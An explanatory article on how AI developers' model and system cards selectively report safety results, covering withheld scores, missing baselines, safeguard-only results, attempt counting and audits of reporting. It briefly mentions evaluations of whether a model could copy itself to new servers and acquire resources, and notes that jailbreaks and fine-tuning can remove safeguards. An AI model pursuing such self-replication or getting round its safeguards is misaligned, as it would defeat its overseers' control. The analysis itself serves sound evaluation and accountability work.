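# Selective disclosure in AI model cards: withheld numbers, qualitative summaries and third-party results

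## What are model cards and system cards, and what do they say about safety?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and also covers the safeguards around the model and the reasons for releasing it. The companies that build the most capable language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish system cards with new releases. The card is the fullest account most outsiders will get of how a model did in safety tests.

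The two names overlap in practice, and "card" can refer to either where the difference does not matter. On 6 February, Anthropic staff noted in the change log of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that they had corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page. Four days later, in the same log, they called the previous model's document a "model card".

### The original proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They noted that electronics makers ship a datasheet with each component, while developers of machine-learning models had no standard way to report how well their models worked. Their template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

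"Factors" are things that might change a model's performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the lighting. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors, because an average can hide a failure. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, and her later work with colleagues showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The argument for testing combinations comes from a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that a company with many women in secretarial jobs and many Black workers in its factories could not be discriminating against Black women, even though the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

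"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card gives four error rates by age and gender, with confidence intervals, and states the cut-off at which the program counts a face as smiling. When the program reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

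The template also has card writers list the relevant factors and the factors they evaluated, and explain any difference. The smile detector's card lists race and skin type as relevant factors that were not evaluated because the public dataset had no labels for either. Mitchell and colleagues allowed companies to withhold proprietary training methods and data. They wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and they doubted that standardisation could soon prevent misleading presentation, "whether intended or unintended". They recommended outside audits to complement the cards.

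### From model card to system card

In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta introduced a new format because a card for one model leaves out much of what users encounter in a product. The same kind of image classifier can flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so describing the classifier alone does not explain what the product does. Meta's pilot described how Instagram ranks posts in a feed. The company already saw a conflict between transparency and security, since too much detail could help an attacker reverse-engineer the system.

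OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, also an appendix to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), is an early system card for a large language model. OpenAI credits both earlier formats in a footnote. The card compares an early version of GPT-4, which had few safeguards, with the version OpenAI launched, and it draws on tests by more than 50 outside experts.

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI gives percentages for everyday harms but mostly describes its findings on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy in words. On a standard set of prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Testers researching weapons questions finished faster with GPT-4 than with a search engine, in some cases by several hours, but the card gives no score. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources,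 and found it "ineffective". OpenAI discloses that these testers could not train the model further for the task and never had the final version, which had improved in some of the areas that limited the earlier versions.

By 2024 OpenAI was also using its cards to rate risks. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes a scorecard with four levels of risk, which are low, medium, high and critical. At least on paper, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

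Model cards and system cards have grown longer as their purpose has expanded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Cards can also change after publication, so anyone who quotes one should note the date. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and corrected the model's scores on a set of health evaluations on 22 September, after finding a misconfiguration.

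### The parts of a safety section

Safety sections now rely heavily on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), treats these tests as a key component of AI companies' safety commitments. Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the Mythos 5.1 card is a good example to examine because it contains most of the elements of this kind of reporting.

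Anthropic distinguishes two levels of capability related to chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the few experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel one. Both levels come from Anthropic's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability levels to required safeguards. A threshold is the capability level or test result at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Other developers set their own thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-defended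 real-world systems without human intervention.

For CB-1, Anthropic used two long tasks on acquiring a virus, a multiple-choice virology test with images, and a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past screening at gene-synthesis companies. Experts also worked with the model directly and rated how much it helped them.

A reader also needs to know which version of the model was tested and which safeguards were active. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and these refusals lower its score without showing that it lacks the knowledge. Anthropic therefore took several CB-1 scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. In the card's summary of findings, however, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final version, and two pages later it reports using the earlier one. The right setup depends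 on what is being tested. OpenAI turned off its production safeguards to test how well GPT-6 Astra itself resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), but kept its protections for minors on to test how the model behaves towards teenagers.

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). If elicitation is weak, a low score may reflect the testers' methods more than the model's ability. In the exercises with human participants, Anthropic gave the model web search, research tools and extended time to reason.

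A score means little without a baseline, which is the score of a comparison group, such as human experts or an earlier model, on the same test. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test with images. Human experts averaged 0.221 and the earlier Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so the result is well above the expert average but no improvement on the previous model.

Anthropic also states what score it would find notable. The threshold is the expert average for the image test and 0.80 for the two long tasks, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the DNA test, the model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, and even the "low concern" threshold requires all ten.

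None of these marks is the CB-1 threshold itself, so Anthropic uses judgement to decide whether the model has crossed it. It concludes that the model may have, that it is hard to be fully confident either way, and that safeguards should apply as though it had. It also concludes that the model has not crossed CB-2, and gives reasons that readers can examine and dispute: weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

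### How a score becomes a claim

Suppose a developer fears that its model could help someone fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. Its staff write 100 questions about such failures. The model answers 40% correctly, and a panel of virologists answers 55% correctly. The developer concludes that the model falls short of the experts and therefore rules out the capability.

The conclusion may be wrong even if both figures are correct, because refusals and limited elicitation can lower a model's score. If the model declined 25 of the 100 questions, it answered 40 of the remaining 75 correctly, or 53%, which nearly closes the gap with the experts. Better elicitation could close the rest if, for example, the model had only one attempt and no search tool, and would have reached 60% with more attempts and a search tool.

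The number of questions matters too. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 questions that puts the model between roughly 30% and 50%, below the experts' average. With 20 questions and the same 40%, the range is roughly 19% to 61%, and the experts sit inside it. (Their average has a margin of its own, wide if the panel was small.)

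An expert average depends on who was on the panel. If half the experts specialised in this kind of virus and averaged 70%, while the other half were generalists and averaged 40%, the panel's 55% describes neither group, and a model that scores 40% has matched the generalists. Experts may also be the wrong comparison. If the worry is about amateurs, and amateurs score 20% unaided, a model that scores 40% could help them a lot while staying well below any virologist.

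Finally, it matters when the developer decided that a score below the expert average means the model is safe. The comparison proves much less if the developer chose that rule after seeing the 40% result than if it chose it before the test, when the model could still have failed. Written questions can also stand in for laboratory work only to the extent that someone has shown that success on the questions goes with success in the laboratory.

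A reader who wants to check the claim needs to know how the test relates to the threat, which model version and safeguards were tested, how the model's capabilities were elicited, the number of questions, the make-up of the expert panel and the date of the rule. If a card replaces the figures with "the model performed below the expert baseline", it still makes the same claim, but the reader can no longer do the arithmetic to check it.

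### Who relies on cards

Few outsiders could check a reported result by rerunning the test. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, because the developer may have used private versions of the model or private questions. For example, paying customers normally cannot get the helpful-only version.

Many people have to act on what model and system cards say. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) lists hospitals, schools and public agencies that need to know a model's risks and what changed between versions, and regulators who cannot assess safety without consistent reporting. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) adds researchers who set priorities by documented weaknesses and software developers choosing among competing models. It also says that without this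 information, safety teams trying to detect child abuse material set their cut-offs wrongly, send human reviewers to the wrong places, or give up on the tools. Journalists depend on cards too, since there may be little else to report from on launch day.

Readers of these cards need different information, so a card can serve one reader well and give another nothing useful. A school wants to know how the model responds to a distressed fifteen-year-old. A biosecurity researcher wants the virology score and the conditions under which it was measured. A regulator wants to know whether the evidence supports the decision to release the model.

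### What selective disclosure means

Selective disclosure means publishing some of a company's safety results and leaving out others, whatever the motive. A company might withhold a score because it is embarrassing or because the details could help someone build a weapon.

Selective disclosure differs from lying because every sentence in a selective card can be true. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases of both from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Omission can mislead as badly as falsehood, but showing that it did takes evidence about what the company knew and what readers would have concluded. McCaslin and colleagues also give the example of an AI developer that reports results only for a model with its safeguards applied. The results are accurate, but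 they make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around the safeguards.

A developer that never ran a test is not disclosing selectively, since it has no result to withhold, though one may still blame it for not running the test. Anthropic states that for models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip costly studies, such as trials measuring how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because they are unlikely to change the risk assessment.

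Marked redaction is the visible removal of specific content before publication. Readers can see that something is missing and can ask for it. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 links to a file named "Redacted Risk Report", so readers know the report is incomplete. When a gap is unmarked, readers may not be able to tell whether the developer never ran a test or ran it and withheld the result.

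## In what ways can a card leave a result out?

Omissions range from the obvious, such as a model released with no card at all, to the nearly invisible, such as a missing caveat that only someone with the previous card would notice. The best-documented cases date from spring 2025, and several of the developers involved have since changed what they publish.

### No card at launch

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it promoted the model as its most capable yet. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson first said this on 2 April, and Google had still not published a card when the article came out a week later. In 2023, Google had promised the White House to publish reports on all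 major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art.

OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before its system card. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues noted in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that OpenAI at first gave only a "medium" risk rating for the underlying model and promised a card later. OpenAI allowed itself to release models rated "medium" but no higher, so readers had good reason to want to know how close this one came to "high".

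Google's card appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the model. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He offered two possible explanations, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding results until the model was open to all users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It described the model as a preview and planned a longer technical report for the final version.

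A less damning version of Bankston's first explanation is that Google could have released Gemini 2.5 before finishing a new round of tests and still have followed its own safety framework. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards, and sets alert thresholds well below them. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. In an updated card of 9 May, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

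The updated card also contained the results missing from the April card, including that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with high-impact cyberattacks. Google judged the model to be below the critical level but began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

Both companies did better with some later models. OpenAI published its safety report for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, on the day it released them in April 2025. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it called "not a frontier model" but advertised as more capable than GPT-4o. In November 2025 Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which it said contained more essential information than its earlier cards. Google moved the dangerous-capability tests to a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework).

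### A test without its result

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (April 2025) also names tests without reporting their results. It lists evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework but gives no results for them, only a promise of a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon".

Meta similarly published no scores that month for its tests of biological and cyber threats from Llama 4. It wrote in the model card that it had worked with subject-matter experts and paid special attention to three areas: child safety, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials (the passage is reproduced by ConductAtlas, an archive of company documents). Bowen and colleagues point out that for the earlier Llama 3.1, Meta had at least stated that it had not detected a meaningful uplift for malicious actors, though it gave no figures for that either.

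A reader who knows only that a test took place cannot tell whether the model failed it completely or did alarmingly well. Naming the test is still better than omitting it, because people then know what to ask for. Meta also publishes the weights of its Llama models (the trained parameters needed to run them), so outsiders could run many of the public tests. But publishing the weights also makes the missing results more serious, because anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away.

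Anthropic was more open about one such gap. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it wrote that the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests its models for nuclear and radiological risks, and that Anthropic does not publish the results. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics, to protect sensitive information. Readers can tell from this passage that the results exist and who has them, though not what they are.

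### A comparison in words

The same card contains the best-known case of Anthropic reporting a result only as a comparison. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on three simulated networks, or "ranges", of 25 to 50 computers each. The model had to plan and carry out a long attack using software that experts had designed for the purpose. Anthropic reported that the model "achieved generally higher performance than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three ranges", but gave no figures.

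If Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 20%, this sentence would be true whether Opus 4 scored 25% or 95%. In fact, Sonnet 3.7 reportedly succeeded on two of the three networks, which would put Opus 4 towards the top of the scale. The word "generally" adds more doubt, because it could mean that Opus 4 did worse on some measures.

Anthropic gave exact figures for its other cyber tests. Claude Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 challenges on attacking web applications, 8 of 22 on cryptography and 2 of 4 on smaller networks. But Anthropic gave no exact figures for the three large networks, which it had described as its most realistic test of autonomous cyber operations and named among its key indicators of catastrophic risk. It concluded that the model's cyber capabilities were not catastrophically risky, but readers could not check the strongest evidence for that conclusion.

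Anthropic may not have thought the omission was important. Its framework set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities at the time, so no score would have triggered stronger safeguards by itself. An attack on dozens of machines can also partly succeed, which is harder to summarize than a count of solved puzzles, though a short table could have shown it. Anthropic used the same sentence in the first edition of the card and added no figure when it revised the card in July and September 2025.

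Anthropic was clearer about the smaller model in the same card, stating that it had not tested Claude Sonnet 4 on these networks. The *Claude Sonnet 4.6 System Card* (2026) had no separate section for the networks among its cyber evaluations.

### A score without a baseline or threshold

By May 2025 Google had published scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Google reported that the model did better than earlier Gemini models on every set, but did not compare it with human experts, so readers could not tell whether its scores were good.

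*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) redrew Google's chart with expert scores added. The model beat the experts on three of the sets, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The original chart gives a very different impression. However, the virology comparison is unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the test than the model did. A developer might leave out a human baseline for this reason, though it could also print the baseline and explain the mismatch.

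Google regarded the knowledge in the multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so it did not rest its conclusion on these scores. Its experts also asked the model open-ended questions and judged that the answers did not "consistently or completely" get a person through the hardest stages of making a weapon. That judgment may well have been right, but Google did not describe what answers would have led it to the opposite conclusion, so readers can't tell how close the model came to it. Reed and colleagues also looked for such conditions in the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and found no concrete ones.

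A card can also report scores but leave out the alert threshold they are compared with. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and published the scores but not the threshold: the model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard. The next version, from May, solved 5 easy, 13 medium and 4 hard challenges, and Google found that it performed roughly as well as the previous one. Readers could not work out how many more hard challenges the model would have had to solve to change Google's conclusion.

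Readers can also learn less from a published threshold than they might expect. Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 2.53 times. It considered anything up to 2.8 times acceptable, and 5 times or more a significant additional risk.

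But if the control group scores 25%, even a perfect plan is an uplift of only 4 times (100 ÷ 25), so no model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial. Anthropic also offered an alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, it was impossible too, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. Perhaps Anthropic chose these numbers before it knew how well people would do without the model. It did not apply them mechanically, and decided that 2.53 was close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

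### Results only with safeguards, or only without

Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should report how a model performs both with and without its safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what someone could get out of the model by jailbreaking, fine-tuning or stealing it. Tests with safeguards show whether the model refuses dangerous requests, including from people who try hard to get round the refusals.

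They found that developers often reported results for a model only with its safeguards or only without them. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without clearly defining the term, and gave no results for the safeguarded models on the same dangers. OpenAI reported both kinds of results for o1.

Bowen and colleagues then compared four models themselves. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They also rewrote the questions as requests someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

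| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 would look the same on a card that reported only knowledge, although GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests far more often. If the card reported only compliance, o1 would look the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 knew much more chemistry and would be more dangerous if someone broke its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues present the comparison as a proof of concept. Harmless questions are only a rough substitute for testing the model without its safeguards, and a model that complies with a request may still give a wrong answer.

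Either choice can be honest. A developer may test only the safeguarded model because it thinks the version people will use is the one that matters, or only the unprotected version because it wants to see the worst case. But low scores from a safeguarded model also suit a company that wants its model to look harmless, and a company that reports only the worst case doesn't have to show that its safeguards work.

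A year later, Anthropic reported more in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It gave the rates at which the released models responded harmlessly to bad requests, and it used helpful-only versions, where it had them, to test for dangerous knowledge. Unexpectedly, the final models scored higher than the helpful-only ones on one of the two long virology tasks. Removing the safeguards doesn't always give the highest score, so even a card that reports only results without safeguards may understate what a model can do.

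### A caveat or a test that disappears

LAB-Bench is a public test of biology research skills. Anthropic uses four parts of it, which cover reading figures, understanding laboratory protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. In its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reportedly called the test saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them. The company reportedly no longer accepted the test as grounds for ruling out dangerous capabilities.

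Anthropic used LAB-Bench again for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 but left the remark out. It set the threshold at human performance on all four parts. Claude Opus 4 reached or passed the human score on three of them but did much worse at reading figures, so it fell below the threshold. Someone who read only the new card could take this as evidence of safety, without learning that Anthropic had apparently stopped treating it that way.

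Omitting the caveat made little practical difference for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic decided on other grounds that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards. The caveat mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic judged to be below the level of concern and which was approaching human performance on the same three parts. Anthropic may have changed its mind about the test, or someone may have forgotten to carry the remark over. Anthropic did make a similar remark elsewhere in the same card, where it called a virology test saturated.

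Developers sometimes drop a whole test, and they can have good reasons to. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reports that most public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge have saturated. A test on which every new model does well wastes the reader's time and the developer's. A test can also turn out to be unreliable. Claude Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27, but Anthropic warned that human grading made this score unreliable.

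These questions no longer had their own section in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, while LAB-Bench still did. When a developer drops a test, readers can no longer follow the trend from one model to the next. Unless the card includes a sentence explaining why, they also can't tell whether the test had stopped being useful or the next score would have looked bad.

### Numbers that hide the result

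A card can report how much a result changed but leave out the result itself. In its April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported that the model's rate of safety violations in text was 3.6 percentage points lower than that of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It did not give either rate, though it described violation rates as low. The difference alone could mean a fall from 5% to 1.4%, which would be a large improvement, or from 50% to 46.4%, which would leave the model still committing violations almost half the time.

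A month later, the May card listed the improvement for the same version of the model as 7.0 points for text instead of 3.6, and 0.8 points for images instead of 4.2. Google said it had improved its tests and that readers should not compare the new figures with the old. The warning was fair, but readers of both cards still didn't know how often the model broke the rules.

The form of a test can hide progress as well. The virology test with images, which Anthropic also used for Claude Opus 4, comes in two forms. The easier form asks the model to pick a single correct answer, while the harder one requires it to pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. With five options, a blind guess is right one time in five on the easier form, but only one time in 31 on the harder form, where any combination might be correct.

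OpenAI used the easier form for o3 in April 2025. The model scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so the result showed no improvement in solving virology problems. SecureBio, the organisation that made the test, then tried both models on the harder form, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may no longer have been able to show improvement.

OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the answer format alone does not explain the difference between 59% and 44%. The comparison between the two models is still informative, because both took each form. Readers got the wrong idea about o3, but there is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier form to hide anything. SecureBio recommended the harder one only after OpenAI had published its report, and in the same report OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed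 a different test.

The method of counting can change a score considerably, as Google's results on RE-Bench show. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A score of 1 means that the model matched a good human-written solution. Google first reported an average of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a score of 0.73 in the card of 9 May.

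The model had not changed. Google explained that it had recalculated the result "using METR's methodology", and the main difference appears to be that it now counted several attempts instead of one. It corrected the chart and the table, but still wrote elsewhere in the card that the model achieved roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average. Google also kept its conclusion that the model was far from matching human researchers. Since the score became almost five times as high without affecting that conclusion, readers need to know what score would affect it, and Google did not tell them.

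### One attempt or many

Repeated attempts raise a model's chance of solving a task at least once. Suppose a model either solves a task or fails it, with a 15% chance of success on each independent attempt. It has an 85% chance of failing each attempt, so its chance of failing ten in a row is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, and its chance of succeeding at least once is about 80%. In general, a model with a chance *p* of success per attempt has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts.

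Both 15% and 80% are correct descriptions of this model, and a card that gives only one of them, without the number of attempts, could make it look weak or strong. (Google's 0.15 was an average of partial scores and not a chance of success, so the formula does not explain its jump to 0.73.)

The assumption of independence greatly affects the calculated score. A model that always solves the same 15 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest will score 15% on a single attempt and still 15% after ten. Most models fall between this case and full independence, so readers cannot calculate the score for ten attempts from the score for one. The developer has to run the attempts and report the results.

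Which number is more useful depends on the danger. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attack has worked and can easily try again, so the chance of at least one success in several attempts is a reasonable measure. Someone following instructions for growing a virus may not know which of ten answers is right, and may spend weeks finding out that one of them was wrong, so the chance of success on a single attempt is a more accurate measure.

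For its cyber tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. Under this rule, a model that solves a challenge once in 50 tries has about a 45% chance of getting credit for it. Anthropic noted that success after many attempts might not help novices, who need the model to do everything by itself, but could help experts.

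## How much do developers report when outsiders count?

Several groups have tried to count how often developers leave results out, since a few striking omissions cannot show this. Some checked a handful of reports against a long list and found that even the most detailed reports of 2025 left out much of the method. Others scanned thousands of models for a few facts and found that most published scores lack the settings needed to repeat the test.

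### Three reports, line by line

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria for describing tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Group of criteria | Number | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Does the report give an example question and answer? |
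| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions does the test have? |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active? |
| Performance | 3 | How uncertain is the score? |
| Baseline | 5 | Who were the human experts? |
| Interpretation | 5 | What result would have changed the conclusion? |

The standard rates only how well a developer describes a test, so a full description of a useless test would earn full marks. It covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. It excludes red-teaming, in which experts try to get a model to behave dangerously, and trials with human participants.

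A report partly meets a criterion if it contains a stated minimum, and fully meets it if it also contains all or most of a longer list of details. A developer that withholds a detail for security reasons can still get credit if an independent party has seen the detail and vouches for it.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts separately compared the report with each criterion, noted the relevant passages and wrote a short reason for their verdict. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. They sent the results to each company's safety team, invited objections and considered them before finalizing the scores. The check on the Gemini report was weaker because only one analyst had time to do the first reading.

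Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. For example, one set applies if people grade the answers and another if a model does. The comparison counts each set of alternatives once, for a total of 23 criteria. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including 8 that were fully met by one or more. No report even partly met the remaining 7.

These totals make each report look better than it is, because they combine the best features of all three. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for an OpenAI test about laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google no more than 5 of 19.

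Developers could close part of this gap by adopting each other's reporting practices. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test. Google published confidence intervals for it but no human baseline, and the other two did the reverse.

Copying would not help with the seven criteria that nobody met. For example, no report fully described its elicitation, included an example question, or stated a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion. The last omission is probably the most serious, as Google's conclusions about Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

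The missing example questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic's 33 questions about biological weapons cover "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but readers do not know whether a typical question requires the model to recall a fact or to plan an experiment. Claude Opus 4's score of 17 would mean something different in each case. OpenAI showed in 2024 that a developer can publish an example with the dangerous details removed. Publishing a single question is also unlikely to spoil the test for later models.

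Reed and colleagues picked reports that were among the most detailed of their time and passed over companies that had published too little to compare, so the industry as a whole probably did worse. But the developers wrote their reports before STREAM came out, so they could not have followed it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped write the standard they applied, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently.

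### A hundred thousand published scores

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, asked much simpler questions about far more results. They collected 101,843 results (101,955 by a second count in the paper) for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to catastrophic risk.

For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they looked for the minimum information someone would need to rerun the test. This included settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length, which matters because a model that reaches the limit before it finishes reasoning may get the question wrong. For agents, which take many steps with tools, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits.

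Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of these items. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agent tests included the plan or the limits.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result. The outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers reported none.

Readers can rarely check one score against another, because 98.2% of the pairs had a result from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, which can easily move a score that much on a short test, so these differences don't show that anyone cheated. But when the settings are missing, readers can't tell whether chance, elicitation or a mistake explains the difference.

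The benchmarks were also poorly documented. Reuel and colleagues listed 28 documentation fields, such as a benchmark's purpose and known limits (the match with STREAM's 28 criteria is coincidental). The median benchmark's documentation included 10.7% of these fields.

These figures may overstate how much is unpublished. The data come from common testing tools, public leaderboards and volunteer contributions, so a developer could have stated a setting in a paper without it reaching the database. The database also contains little about the private tests in system cards, because developers often don't release the questions and outsiders therefore can't report a second score.

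### Whether a card mentions safety at all

Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers share models, many of them much smaller than the ones that come with a system card. They rated each card's coverage of 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent.

More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, though often superficially, and about 60% listed uses the developer did not intend. The cards used 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information, so searching a large set of cards for one heading will miss much of what developers published.

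In a second exercise, Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models automatically. A program searched the web for documentation on each topic, three language models rated what it found, and the majority decided. Severe risks and safety evaluations accounted for 45 of the 100 points. Together, the 50 models lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these topics was worth four points per model, or 200 across all 50, so the models lost 74% of the points available for deception.

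The whole exercise cost less than $3, so it is easy to repeat. However, Mamirov and colleagues do not report checking the language models' ratings against human ratings. A specific, well-written passage about a weak test could also earn the top rating.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, used a stricter standard when it counted releases by Chinese developers. It looked for an actual safety result, whereas a general remark about safety was enough for the lowest passing grade in the Hugging Face study. It matched a result to 31 of 857 releases, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were published by launch. Counting releases can make an industry look worse than it is if many are minor variants of one model, but even with a generous allowance for that, most releases would have no safety result.

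### A company's openness in general

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, rather than single documents, on 100 indicators ranging from the sources of training data to a model's effects on the economy. The average score was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Companies tended to publish evaluations of both capabilities and risks, and were much more secretive about training data and computing power. But they said little about their evaluation methods, gave too little information for others to reproduce the results, and only sometimes let outsiders test a model before release.

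No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the answers will score too high. On an ordinary benchmark, the inflated score benefits the developer, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so developers have their own reason to check for overlap.

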